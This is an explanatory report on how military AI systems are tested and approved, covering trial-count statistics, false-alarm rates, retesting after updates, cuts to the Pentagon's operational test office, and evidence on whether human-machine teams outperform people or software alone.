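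When the important numbers are unknown and waiting would do harm, an interim approval is often the most defensible choice, provided it is really temporary. It should specify the places and targets it covers, the mistakes that would lead to its suspension, the data the unit must collect, and the date it expires unless someone signs it again. Without an end date, the system will tend to stay in use because units have come to rely on it, and an official who wants to withdraw it will have to prove it is unsafe.

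## How much testing is enough

Whether to field the base-defence gun or wait depends partly on how often it fires at something it should not. Testers have to estimate that rate before anyone relies on the gun, and the rarer a mistake is, the more trials they need to find it. This work, called TEV&V, has four parts. Testing produces data, and evaluation interprets it. Verification compares a system with its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A drone that detects 95% of the tanks in a set of photographs, as its contract requires, passes verification. It may still fail validation if the enemy parks its tanks under netting and none of the photographs showed netting.

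### What each kind of test establishes

The US military divides testing by stage and purpose. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, contractors and government engineers run developmental tests to find design faults before production or deployment starts. Government testers run operational tests under realistic conditions, before full-rate production, to judge whether a system is effective and suitable. Broadly, that means whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system and keep it working. Live-fire tests show how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does.

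In a developmental test of target-ranking software, testers might run it on 10,000 images whose contents they already know and count its errors. In an operational test, they would give it to an intelligence staff during an exercise, with late imagery, an unreliable data link and tired officers. The developmental test can measure the software's error rate closely but reveals little about how the staff works with it. The operational test shows this, but a two-week exercise may include only a few dozen important decisions, too few to measure a rare error.

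The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, specifies no minimum score or number of trials. Each programme sets its own performance requirements, and the amount of testing depends on the risk. The manual requires testers to examine, among other things, how often a system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how well users can predict its actions.

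A single pass mark for all systems would be hard to defend. An error rate of 2% may be acceptable in software that sorts photographs for an analyst but intolerable in an automated gun near an airport. Measures of performance can also conflict. If a new version of the software finds more tanks but mistakes more tractors for tanks, nobody can call it better or worse without deciding how much harm those mistakes do.

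The way a system fails matters too. In her Brookings commentary, Motley imagines a machine that cannot identify targets in bad weather. It might stop searching and follow another procedure, or it might search endlessly because the condition for its next step is never met. Either would count as one failure, but an operator can plan around the first much more easily.

### An average can hide a total failure

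Motley's 90% accurate machine can still fail every time in poor visibility. Suppose testers run 900 trials in clear weather and 100 in fog, and the machine gets every clear-weather trial right and every foggy trial wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 90%.

Now a commander takes it to a theatre that is foggy 40% of the time. Its expected success rate there is

*0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 0% = 60%*

The machine is the same. The 90% figure came from the mix of weather in the trials, which may only have reflected the season when the range was available.

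Testers can report results separately for each kind of weather, so that commanders can use the ones for the weather they expect. If a machine works well in clear weather but poorly in fog, a commander who knew only the average would trust it too much in fog and too little in clear weather. With the breakdown, the commander would keep it out of fog and could rely on it the rest of the time. Officials could also use the breakdown to set the operating envelope, approving the machine for clear weather and requiring more work before anyone uses it in fog.

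This depends on testers recording the condition that matters. If low sun caused the failures and nobody noted the time of day, the failures would look random and the same 90% would hide them.

### Counting trials

Even 900 successes in a row do not prove that the machine never fails in clear weather. Suppose its true chance of failure in each trial is *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers usually want a system that fails at rate *p* to have no more than a 5% chance of passing, which they call 95% confidence:

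*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number of trials that will do:

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

For a failure rate of 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a quick approximation. The 900 clear-weather successes therefore rule out a failure rate above about one in 300, but not a rate of one in 1,000.

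The 95% describes the test, not the machine being tested. If many machines that each failed 1% of the time took the 299-trial test, about one in 20 would pass. The test also rejects some good machines, since one that fails an average of once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials to support the same claim. They also have to choose the rule in advance, because if they add trials until the tally is good enough, the real confidence will be lower than stated.

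These numbers apply to one setting. A drone might have to work in clear weather, rain and fog; in desert, forest and towns; by day and by night; and with and without jamming. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 settings.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials in one setting | Failure-free trials in 36 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,044 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,764 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 107,820 |

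Few programmes could afford to run the trials in the bottom row with real aircraft. Requiring no failures over that many trials would also be unreasonable. A drone that failed once in 1,000 trials in every setting would fail about 11 times in 10,764 trials, so it would almost certainly be rejected.

Testers can run fewer tests if they assume that results carry over between settings, for instance that fog does the same harm over forest as over desert. They can also use combinatorial testing, which the manual recommends, to check for interactions between conditions. In the drone example, nine well-chosen combinations cover every pair of conditions, such as fog with jamming or night with forest. Testing these nine would reveal a fault that always appears when two conditions coincide. But it would not measure the failure rate in each of the 36 settings, and it could miss a fault that requires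 fog, forest and jamming together. The Pentagon's page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing "has become challenging for many AI components".

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose testers film ten flights past a parked truck and extract 299 images, and the software recognises the truck in all of them. If the software tends to succeed or fail throughout a flight, because the light and angle barely change, the testers have something closer to ten trials than 299. Ten successes rule out only a failure rate above about 26%, and extracting more images from the same flights would barely improve that figure.

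Trials must also represent the conditions of use. A test range may have clean vehicles, familiar roads and a target that appears on schedule. However many times a system succeeds there, the results don't show how it will perform with muddy vehicles in a crowded town. The calculation accounts for having too few trials but not for unrepresentative ones, so a very large test can give a precise estimate that doesn't apply where the system will be used.

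Developers can unintentionally spoil a test by adjusting the software until it does well on the test images. The manual therefore separates four sets of data. Developers teach the model with training data, tune it with validation data, and share an ordinary test set with the testers. The testers keep an independent test set to themselves, which has no items in common with the other three. This set must represent operations, include unfamiliar conditions, and allow for faulty inputs, and it should grow over time.

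### When real targets are rare

A small error rate can produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose surveillance software examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software detects 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 95 launchers and 999 harmless vehicles, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are real.

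The Department of Defense manual defines accuracy as the share of all classifications that are correct, precision as the share of alarms that are real, and recall as the share of real targets that the software finds. This software has 99% accuracy and 95% recall, but only 9% precision. A program that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet its accuracy would be 99.9%. The manual requires test plans to include all three measures, which makes it harder for a supplier to report only the most favorable one.

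Precision also depends on how common targets are. If half the vehicles on a test range are launchers, about 99% of the software's alarms will be real. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the same software's figure is about 91%. A supplier may honestly report precision from a range full of targets, but the figure does not apply where targets are scarce. Approvers need the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, along with an estimate of how common targets will be in the theatre.

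To make half of the alarms real in the original example, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.095%. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, they would have to test about 3,150 harmless vehicles in a row without an alarm. Detection is harder to test because launchers are rare. Testers would need ordinary footage of roughly 299,000 vehicles to see 299 launchers, so they have to stage or simulate most of the launchers.

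A second sensor may be a cheaper remedy. If it confirms 95% of the real launchers and rules out 99% of the false alarms, about 90 real alarms and ten false ones remain, so precision rises from 9% to 90%. This calculation again assumes that the two systems make errors independently. If engineers trained both on pictures of the same trucks, both may mistake a lorry carrying a long tube for a launcher.

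### What simulation adds

Testers can't fly an airliner past a live gun 2,995 times to see whether the gun fires. The manual calls for simulating rare and dangerous conditions, and for combining simulated forces with real equipment and operators. The Army already builds digital models of its vehicle test ranges. Army officials told GAO that they could run far more repetitions this way than on a physical range, and could simulate weather that wasn't present on the day.

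Simulation is particularly useful for finding the conditions in which a system stops working. Engineers can gradually thicken simulated fog until the drone loses its target, then test the real drone in fog of about that density. They can also rerun a failure with only one detail changed, which is rarely possible outdoors.

But simulated trials share the simulator's mistakes. If it draws fog as an even haze when real fog drifts in patches, 100,000 runs will all contain that error. Testers therefore have to compare some simulated results with live ones, and the manual requires formal checks of how faithfully a simulation represents both the system and its surroundings. Engineers are still developing more ambitious tools such as digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system that they update with data from the real one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that few programmes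 had digital twins that fully met its standards.

An average over natural weather doesn't predict a machine's success rate against an enemy who adapts, because the enemy can change the conditions. In the fog example, the machine succeeded 60% of the time in a theatre that had fog 40% of the time. If the enemy learns about this weakness and can make smoke whenever the machine approaches, the success rate falls towards zero.

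Simulation can test a drone against thousands of variations on a known decoy, but it cannot show how often the enemy will use the decoy or how the drone will handle a trick that nobody has programmed. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and reward them for finding new tricks. The manual requires live-fire tests to include attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting the data it learns from ("poisoning") or disguising objects to mislead it ("evasion"). These attacks can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in use, because the attackers are deliberately looking for failures. If the attackers find none, the system may be robust, or they may have lacked the enemy's time and ingenuity.

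### When earlier results stop counting

Test results describe one version of a system under particular conditions. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to identify when developers retrain models and what tests follow. Plans must also name the measures that testers will repeat as sensors, data or threats change, and programme managers must record what will trigger new tests after fielding. The manual lets each programme decide how large those tests should be.

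After a model is retrained, earlier test results for the part of the system that uses it may no longer hold. For example, adding foggy pictures to the training data may improve a drone's performance in fog but worsen it in the desert. Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently. Testers should therefore repeat the old tests of the part that uses the model, as well as run new ones in fog. Earlier tests of the drone's engine and wings remain valid because those parts don't use the model.

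A new camera changes the software's input even if the software does not change. Old pictures may no longer resemble that input, so testers may have to collect new ones before they can repeat the old tests. Moving a model to a smaller processor can also change its behaviour if engineers have to compress it, and the manual lists this among the effects testers must consider.

Some test results remain useful in a new theatre. If it has the same vehicles and landscape but more fog, testers can recalculate the overall rate from their results for each condition, as in the example above. They can't do this for snow if they have never tested in it, and a new enemy tactic leaves a similar gap. Drift, a change in performance after fielding, may be so gradual that no single event prompts a test. The manual therefore requires testers to support timely detection of drift in the data and a way to return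 to an earlier version or a safer mode.

Directive 3000.09 leaves open the question of when many small updates add up to a substantial change. Testers could keep the version that officials approved and run it and each new version on the same independent data. The manual recommends a similar technique called differential testing, which treats disagreements between comparable programs as signs of a fault. Comparing the tenth update with the approved version would reveal an accumulated change that a comparison with the ninth might miss. The method would not show which version was right, so people would still have to examine the disagreements.

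Motley warns that continuous testing is expensive and slow, but she gives no figure. If a live drone trial cost $2,000, an invented price, repeating the 10,764 trials in the middle row of the table would cost about $21.5 million. Repeating them after every monthly update would cost nearly $260 million a year, and each round might take longer than a month.

Replaying stored data through each new version costs far less, and the manual requires testers to automate as much as they can. A sensible programme might replay the data after every update, run a sample of live trials when the results shift, and reserve a full campaign for a new sensor or an unfamiliar theatre. The stored data also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, because developers who keep only the versions that score well on it gradually fit the software to the test, even if they never see the pictures. Collecting fresh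 data is therefore a permanent expense, and so is measuring operators, which, as Motley points out, someone has to do by hand.

### Rules for testers and access to data

The manual took effect in December 2024 and concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples labelled by people. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. The manual would normally cover image-recognition software in a drone, but not a chatbot that drafts strike options for a staff. It nevertheless requires testers to plan for "hallucinations", a fault people associate mainly with generative AI. The department's general rules on operational testing still apply to excluded systems, but testers have to work out the AI-specific procedures themselves.

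Testers also depend on developers for training data and technical details of the model. The manual requires programme managers to provide these to testers, which usually means writing access into the contract before work begins. Air Force officials told GAO that obtaining data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Testers are often brought in too late to ask for access in the contract. In nearly half of the eight weapon programmes GAO examined, officials said they had not sought testers' advice when planning the purchase.

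GAO responded in December 2025 with 13 recommendations to the secretary of defense and the three military departments. It called for involving testers in planning purchases, testing designs repeatedly with the aid of digital twins, and getting continuing advice from users. Under the last recommendation, the rules for buying weapons, as well as those for testing them, would require testers to be involved early. The recommendations apply to weapons generally, but they suit AI especially well because engineers can update software long after a traditional test campaign would have finished.

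The department accepted seven recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy to include formal user agreements in test plans. Officials also asked for an estimate of costs and savings, but GAO replied that the department needed to weigh the costs itself. Progress has been slow, partly because some offices are waiting for others. The testing offices said they could not require early involvement until the purchasing rules changed, and the Navy also wanted to wait for department-wide rules. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in an August letter that the department had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations.

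### The cut at the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, oversees realistic testing across the services. Congress created it in 1983 after failures in weapons testing, and it must approve operational test plans for major weapon programmes. The services run most of the tests themselves, so the office gives the officials who approve a weapon a judgement from outside the service that owns it.

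In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop work that the law did not require. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he considered some of its functions redundant and thought they slowed delivery of the best systems to troops. Former officials feared the loss of independent oversight.

Sources differ on how many civilian posts the office lost. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100, and the senators' letter cites a fall from 126 to 30. The breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the cut. It shows 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, a partial recovery that the senators do not mention. By either starting figure, the office initially lost about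 two-thirds or more of its civilian posts.

The number of programmes on its oversight list also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. On GAO's unit figures, the office had about three programmes for each civilian post before the cut, nearly six just after it and about four by January 2026. This ratio is a crude measure because some posts are administrative, some programmes need far more attention than others, and it doesn't account for expertise. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their field, or both, and that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. A work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and a reduction in secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee.

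GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught. The evidence for added risk comes mainly from the remaining staff, who know the work but would also benefit from having more colleagues. Their complaint is still plausible, because a person who has to learn a new field of warfare and take on extra programmes will examine some of them less closely. The senators wrote that by May 2026 the department had offered no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

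The office covered few programs in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a growing, faster route for prototypes and equipment that the services hope to field within five years. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's list in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Staff feared that the services might use fast routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The senators add that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn the results of the remaining tests.

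### Standard methods and a test range

NSPM-11 ordered standard TEV&V methods, which were due in early October, and an AI test range. Accounts differ on who is responsible for the range. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* says the Pentagon is, while the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* says the range is part of a government-wide roadmap that White House officials had 90 days to write.

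Standard test methods would most help the people who approve systems if they required separate results for each condition, the number of independent trials behind every error rate, and a list of changes that would invalidate the results. A test range could provide jamming, decoys and people trained to deceive the software, which individual programmes may struggle to afford. Testers there could also build a shared library of failures and try each new system against tricks that defeated earlier ones, provided they keep part of the library from the developers.

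## Whether the team does better than the person or the machine alone

Tests on a range can measure how often software makes mistakes, but in most military uses somebody works with the software, and the pair can do worse than the software alone. Suppose target-recognition software is right 90% of the time, and the officer who checks it would be right 75% of the time without help. If the officer corrected some of the software's mistakes and left its right answers alone, the pair would beat both scores. But officers don't know which answers are mistakes, so they accept some wrong answers and overturn some right ones, and the right answers they overturn can outnumber the mistakes they correct.

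*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have prompted doubt. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative.

Trusting a machine too much or too little can cause deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite accidents in 2003 in which faulty identification by Patriot missile systems and crews' habit of relying on the automated settings contributed to three deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified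 the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### When overriding the machine helps

In a two-way choice, such as friend or enemy, the value of a human check depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person catches, and *r* the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly reverses. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one always produces the right one. The team is therefore right when the machine was right and the person left it alone, or when the machine was wrong and the person reversed it:

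*team accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c*

The check helps if this is greater than *p*, the machine's own accuracy. Subtracting *p* from both sides and rearranging gives

*c / r > p / (1 − p)*

For a machine that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, so the share of errors caught must be more than nine times the share of correct answers reversed.

Suppose the officer catches 40% of the machine's errors and reverses 15% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the machine makes 100 errors, of which the officer fixes 40. The officer also reverses 135 of the 900 correct answers. The team gets 805 cases right, while the machine alone would have got 900. Even if the officer caught all 100 errors, the team would still do worse than the machine alone unless the officer also reversed fewer correct answers.

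The condition becomes much stricter as machines improve.

| Machine's accuracy | *c* must exceed *r* by a factor of | Highest tolerable *r* if the person catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 17% |
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

Upgrading the machine can therefore turn a useful human check into a harmful one. Suppose the machine is 90% accurate, and an officer catches 40% of its errors but reverses 3% of its correct answers. The team is then 91.3% accurate. If the machine improves to 95% and the officer behaves as before, the team's accuracy is about 94.2%, slightly below the machine's alone. The officer may also become less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

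Commanders should not weigh every mistake equally, though, as accuracy does. Suppose the 1,000 cases are all recommendations to strike, and 100 of them are wrong. The first officer prevents 40 wrongful strikes and blocks 135 legitimate ones. That check is worth having if a wrongful strike does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a missed legitimate one, and many people would put the ratio far higher. Officials can reasonably keep a check that lowers accuracy, provided they know how many legitimate strikes it blocks.

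A check works best when the machine's errors are concentrated and the operator knows where. Take the earlier machine that always failed in fog and never in clear weather, in the theatre that was foggy 40% of the time. Suppose an operator who is right 75% of the time in any weather takes over only in fog. The team then scores

*0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 90%*

The team's score beats both the operator's 75% and the machine's 60% when each works alone. If the operator instead always trusted their own judgment, the team would also score 75%.

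Testers need all three scores to detect these effects. In the first example, a test that compared officers with and without the software would show an improvement from 75% to 80.5%, which the supplier could truthfully advertise. Testers would need the machine's own score to see that the team did 9.5 points worse than the machine alone. Comparing the team only with the machine would not show whether the unit needed the machine.

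### What experiments find on average

Most published evidence comes from civilian tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the machine alone and the team. They used Hedges' *g* to compare tasks as different as reading medical images and spotting fake reviews. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

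On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it. But these teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, person or AI, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

The direction of the effect depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. For classifying pictures of birds, the scores were 81%, 73% and 90%.

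They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. The hotel result fits the override condition. To improve on a machine that is right 73% of the time, people have to catch a share of its errors more than 2.7 times as large as the share of its correct answers they reverse. People who could barely tell real reviews from fake ones had little basis for choosing which answers to reverse.

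Some of the average loss may come from comparing each team with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher alone, because that score may partly reflect luck. But this would make every team look worse, and teams in which the person was better than the AI still outperformed the person alone.

Results also varied by task. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something open-ended, such as text or an image, though that gain (0.19) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Approving a target resembles the first kind of task, and drafting a battle plan resembles the second. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as most armed forces describe doing with targeting software.

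The AI in these studies is now old, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People assisted by AI did better than unassisted people by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so most researchers had compared the team only with unassisted people, which is the comparison that favours the team.

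AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so individual figures may be wrong. Results vary enormously between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular team will do. The averages still justify expecting anyone who claims that a team beats its better member to prove it.

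### The public, cadets and officers

Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft. They had ten or seven seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice that the survey attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

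People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore increase reliance before deeper knowledge reduces it, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

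Switching is an imperfect sign of automation bias, because someone who was wrong should switch when the advice is right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so those who knew they were guessing had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the predicted chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

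The cadets were better at the task, with 77% of practice answers right against 52% for the comparison group, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Military training may explain it, but so may the kind of person who enters West Point, the three years between the surveys, or the comparison group being drawn from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. AI background did not predict errors in this analysis, which is evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation.

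Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in about 44% and 45% of rounds. This finding is less reliable. They describe counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets, with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, would receive AI advice in about 524 easy rounds, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If so, many of the supposed rejections were cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. The result on automation bias is more reliable, because cadets' first answers were correct more often than the public's, which gave them more correct answers to abandon.

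Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of AI used in a large war and rated their trust in it. Nine features of the descriptions varied at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a mixture of human and machine control. The highest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about as much. Use of the same technology by an adversary made no clear difference.

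These officers did not describe themselves as deferring blindly to machines. Their average trust was above the neutral point for most versions of the technology. Lushenko (2024) summarizes the results less favorably in *Trust but verify*, writing that service members "question the merits" of human-machine teaming. But the survey measured only what officers said, and an officer who expresses careful distrust in a classroom may still accept the fortieth recommendation of a night shift without checking the evidence. Lushenko notes that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

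All three groups are imperfect guides to combat. The public sample shows how beginners behave on an unfamiliar task, and the cadets show that future officers can do better. Neither group used a machine for months, long enough to become complacent, or worked for a commander who wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could tell personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, in which case well-calibrated individuals would not help much. The experiments are good evidence that people both follow bad advice and reject good advice, but their percentages should not go into the override formula for a real unit, which needs its own percentages.

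### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Working battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, took part. In each experiment, companies and an Air Force team wrote software over about two weeks in Las Vegas and tested it in simulated combat.

The first DASH sprint, in April, was about deciding which actions, from attack to rescue, were possible, permitted and desirable in response to something on the battlefield. Battle managers worked through one scenario unaided, then similar ones with the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force public affairs account, reports that teams with software decided seven times faster on average. The software produced three times as many valid solutions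 as the people did, and its errors were "on par with human error." Because everyone worked unaided first, some of the extra speed may have come from practice.

In the second experiment, the software matched weapons to targets, and laboratory staff from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing measured operators' performance and workload. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was again about as accurate as people. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

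Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the project, was more cautious. He told reporters that the plans were not necessarily viable, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his remarks with the enthusiasm of the official release. The size of the speed advantage is also uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software was about 400 times faster than human staff, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's figures of 10 seconds for the software and 16 minutes for the staff make it 96 times faster.

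Claude expected that people would have to check whether the solutions were viable for the foreseeable future. Spending ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would take one person almost 17 hours. In practice, people would look at only the few that the software ranked highest. Its ranking would therefore matter as much as its speed, and the number of solutions would be a poor measure of how well the team worked.

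The third experiment, in September, involved American, Canadian and British operators and more complicated plans, such as a route for a bomber with refuelling and jamming support. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that it usually produced them in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

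The gap is striking, but it is between the best of several programs and typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that "at least one" of the programs made fewer errors than the people, which leaves open how the others did. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* adds that Air Force training does not typically cover scenarios of this kind, so planners who had practised them might have scored higher. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which was one of the things the software had missed in the second experiment. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

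The most important omission is the team's accuracy. The first two experiments were meant to compare people alone with people using software, but the official accounts compare the software's accuracy with people's. The account of the third gives no score for plans that a person had reviewed or corrected. If 97% of a program's plans are valid, a reviewer improves on the program alone only by catching bad plans at more than 32 times the rate at which they reject good ones. Reviewing a plan is easier than writing one, so battle managers may be able to do this, but the published figures don't show whether they did. One participant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This suggests that people were improving plans as well as accepting or rejecting them, so the right test would score the plan that the pair finally sent.

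The Air Force designed the experiments, collected the data and announced the results, and its accounts omit the number of plans scored and the rules for calling one viable. It planned further DASH experiments for 2026. Officials deciding whether to field the software would find the results far more useful if the Air Force published those details, along with separate scores for people alone, the software alone and the two together.

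### Hit rates in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides evidence from combat, though it is rougher. Pilots there steer many small attack drones into their targets by watching video from the drone. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone in the last few hundred metres. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot picks the target and software steers the final approach, so the drone can finish the attack after losing contact.

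Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of such attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need almost seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it. A difference that large probably reflects a real advantage under jamming. But these are estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and such figures generally come from the units that fly the drones and the companies that build them.

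A fair comparison would use pilots of similar skill against similar targets under similar jamming. If units give the guided drones to their best pilots, or send them after slow vehicles in the open, the software will get credit for the pilots' skill or the easier targets. Testers would also need to define success. The software can drift from the chosen tank to a burnt-out wreck beside it, and a pilot who has lost the video may not know that the drone hit the wrong target.

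Even so, terminal guidance has an advantage over many decision aids because the pilot and the software do different jobs, and the software takes over where the pilot's performance collapses. This resembles the case of the operator who took over from the machine only in fog, except that here the machine takes over from the person.

### Comparing the remedies

Armed forces could try to improve a poorly performing team by training its people, showing them how confident the machine is, asking for their judgment before they see its answer, or dividing the task differently. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

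| Remedy | Evidence | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with the public | 8.3% against 18.2% chance of following wrong advice, but training may not be the cause |
| Showing the machine's confidence | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 analysis | No significant difference |
| Asking for the person's judgment first | Both aircraft experiments did this with everyone | None, because there was no comparison group |
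| Dividing the task in advance | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 analysis | *g* of 0.22 against the better performer, from four results; could be zero |
| Dividing the task in advance | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 analysis | Better team results than without it, but an exploratory finding |

Training appears to have the largest effect, but the evidence that it causes the improvement is the weakest. An army could settle this cheaply by randomly assigning half of a class to a course on the machine's known errors, then giving everyone the same mixture of good and bad advice. The course should focus on where that particular machine fails. An operator who knows that a drone misidentifies tractors in snow knows when to override it, whereas a general warning to be sceptical may raise *c* and *r* together.

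The disappointing result for confidence displays is an average over many designs. A display can help only if people act on the stated confidence and it is accurate, meaning that answers marked 60% are right about 60% of the time. The cadets were more willing to follow a well-tested adviser, which suggests that they can use information about reliability, but they received a general description rather than a figure for each answer. Explanations of the machine's reasoning also had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis.

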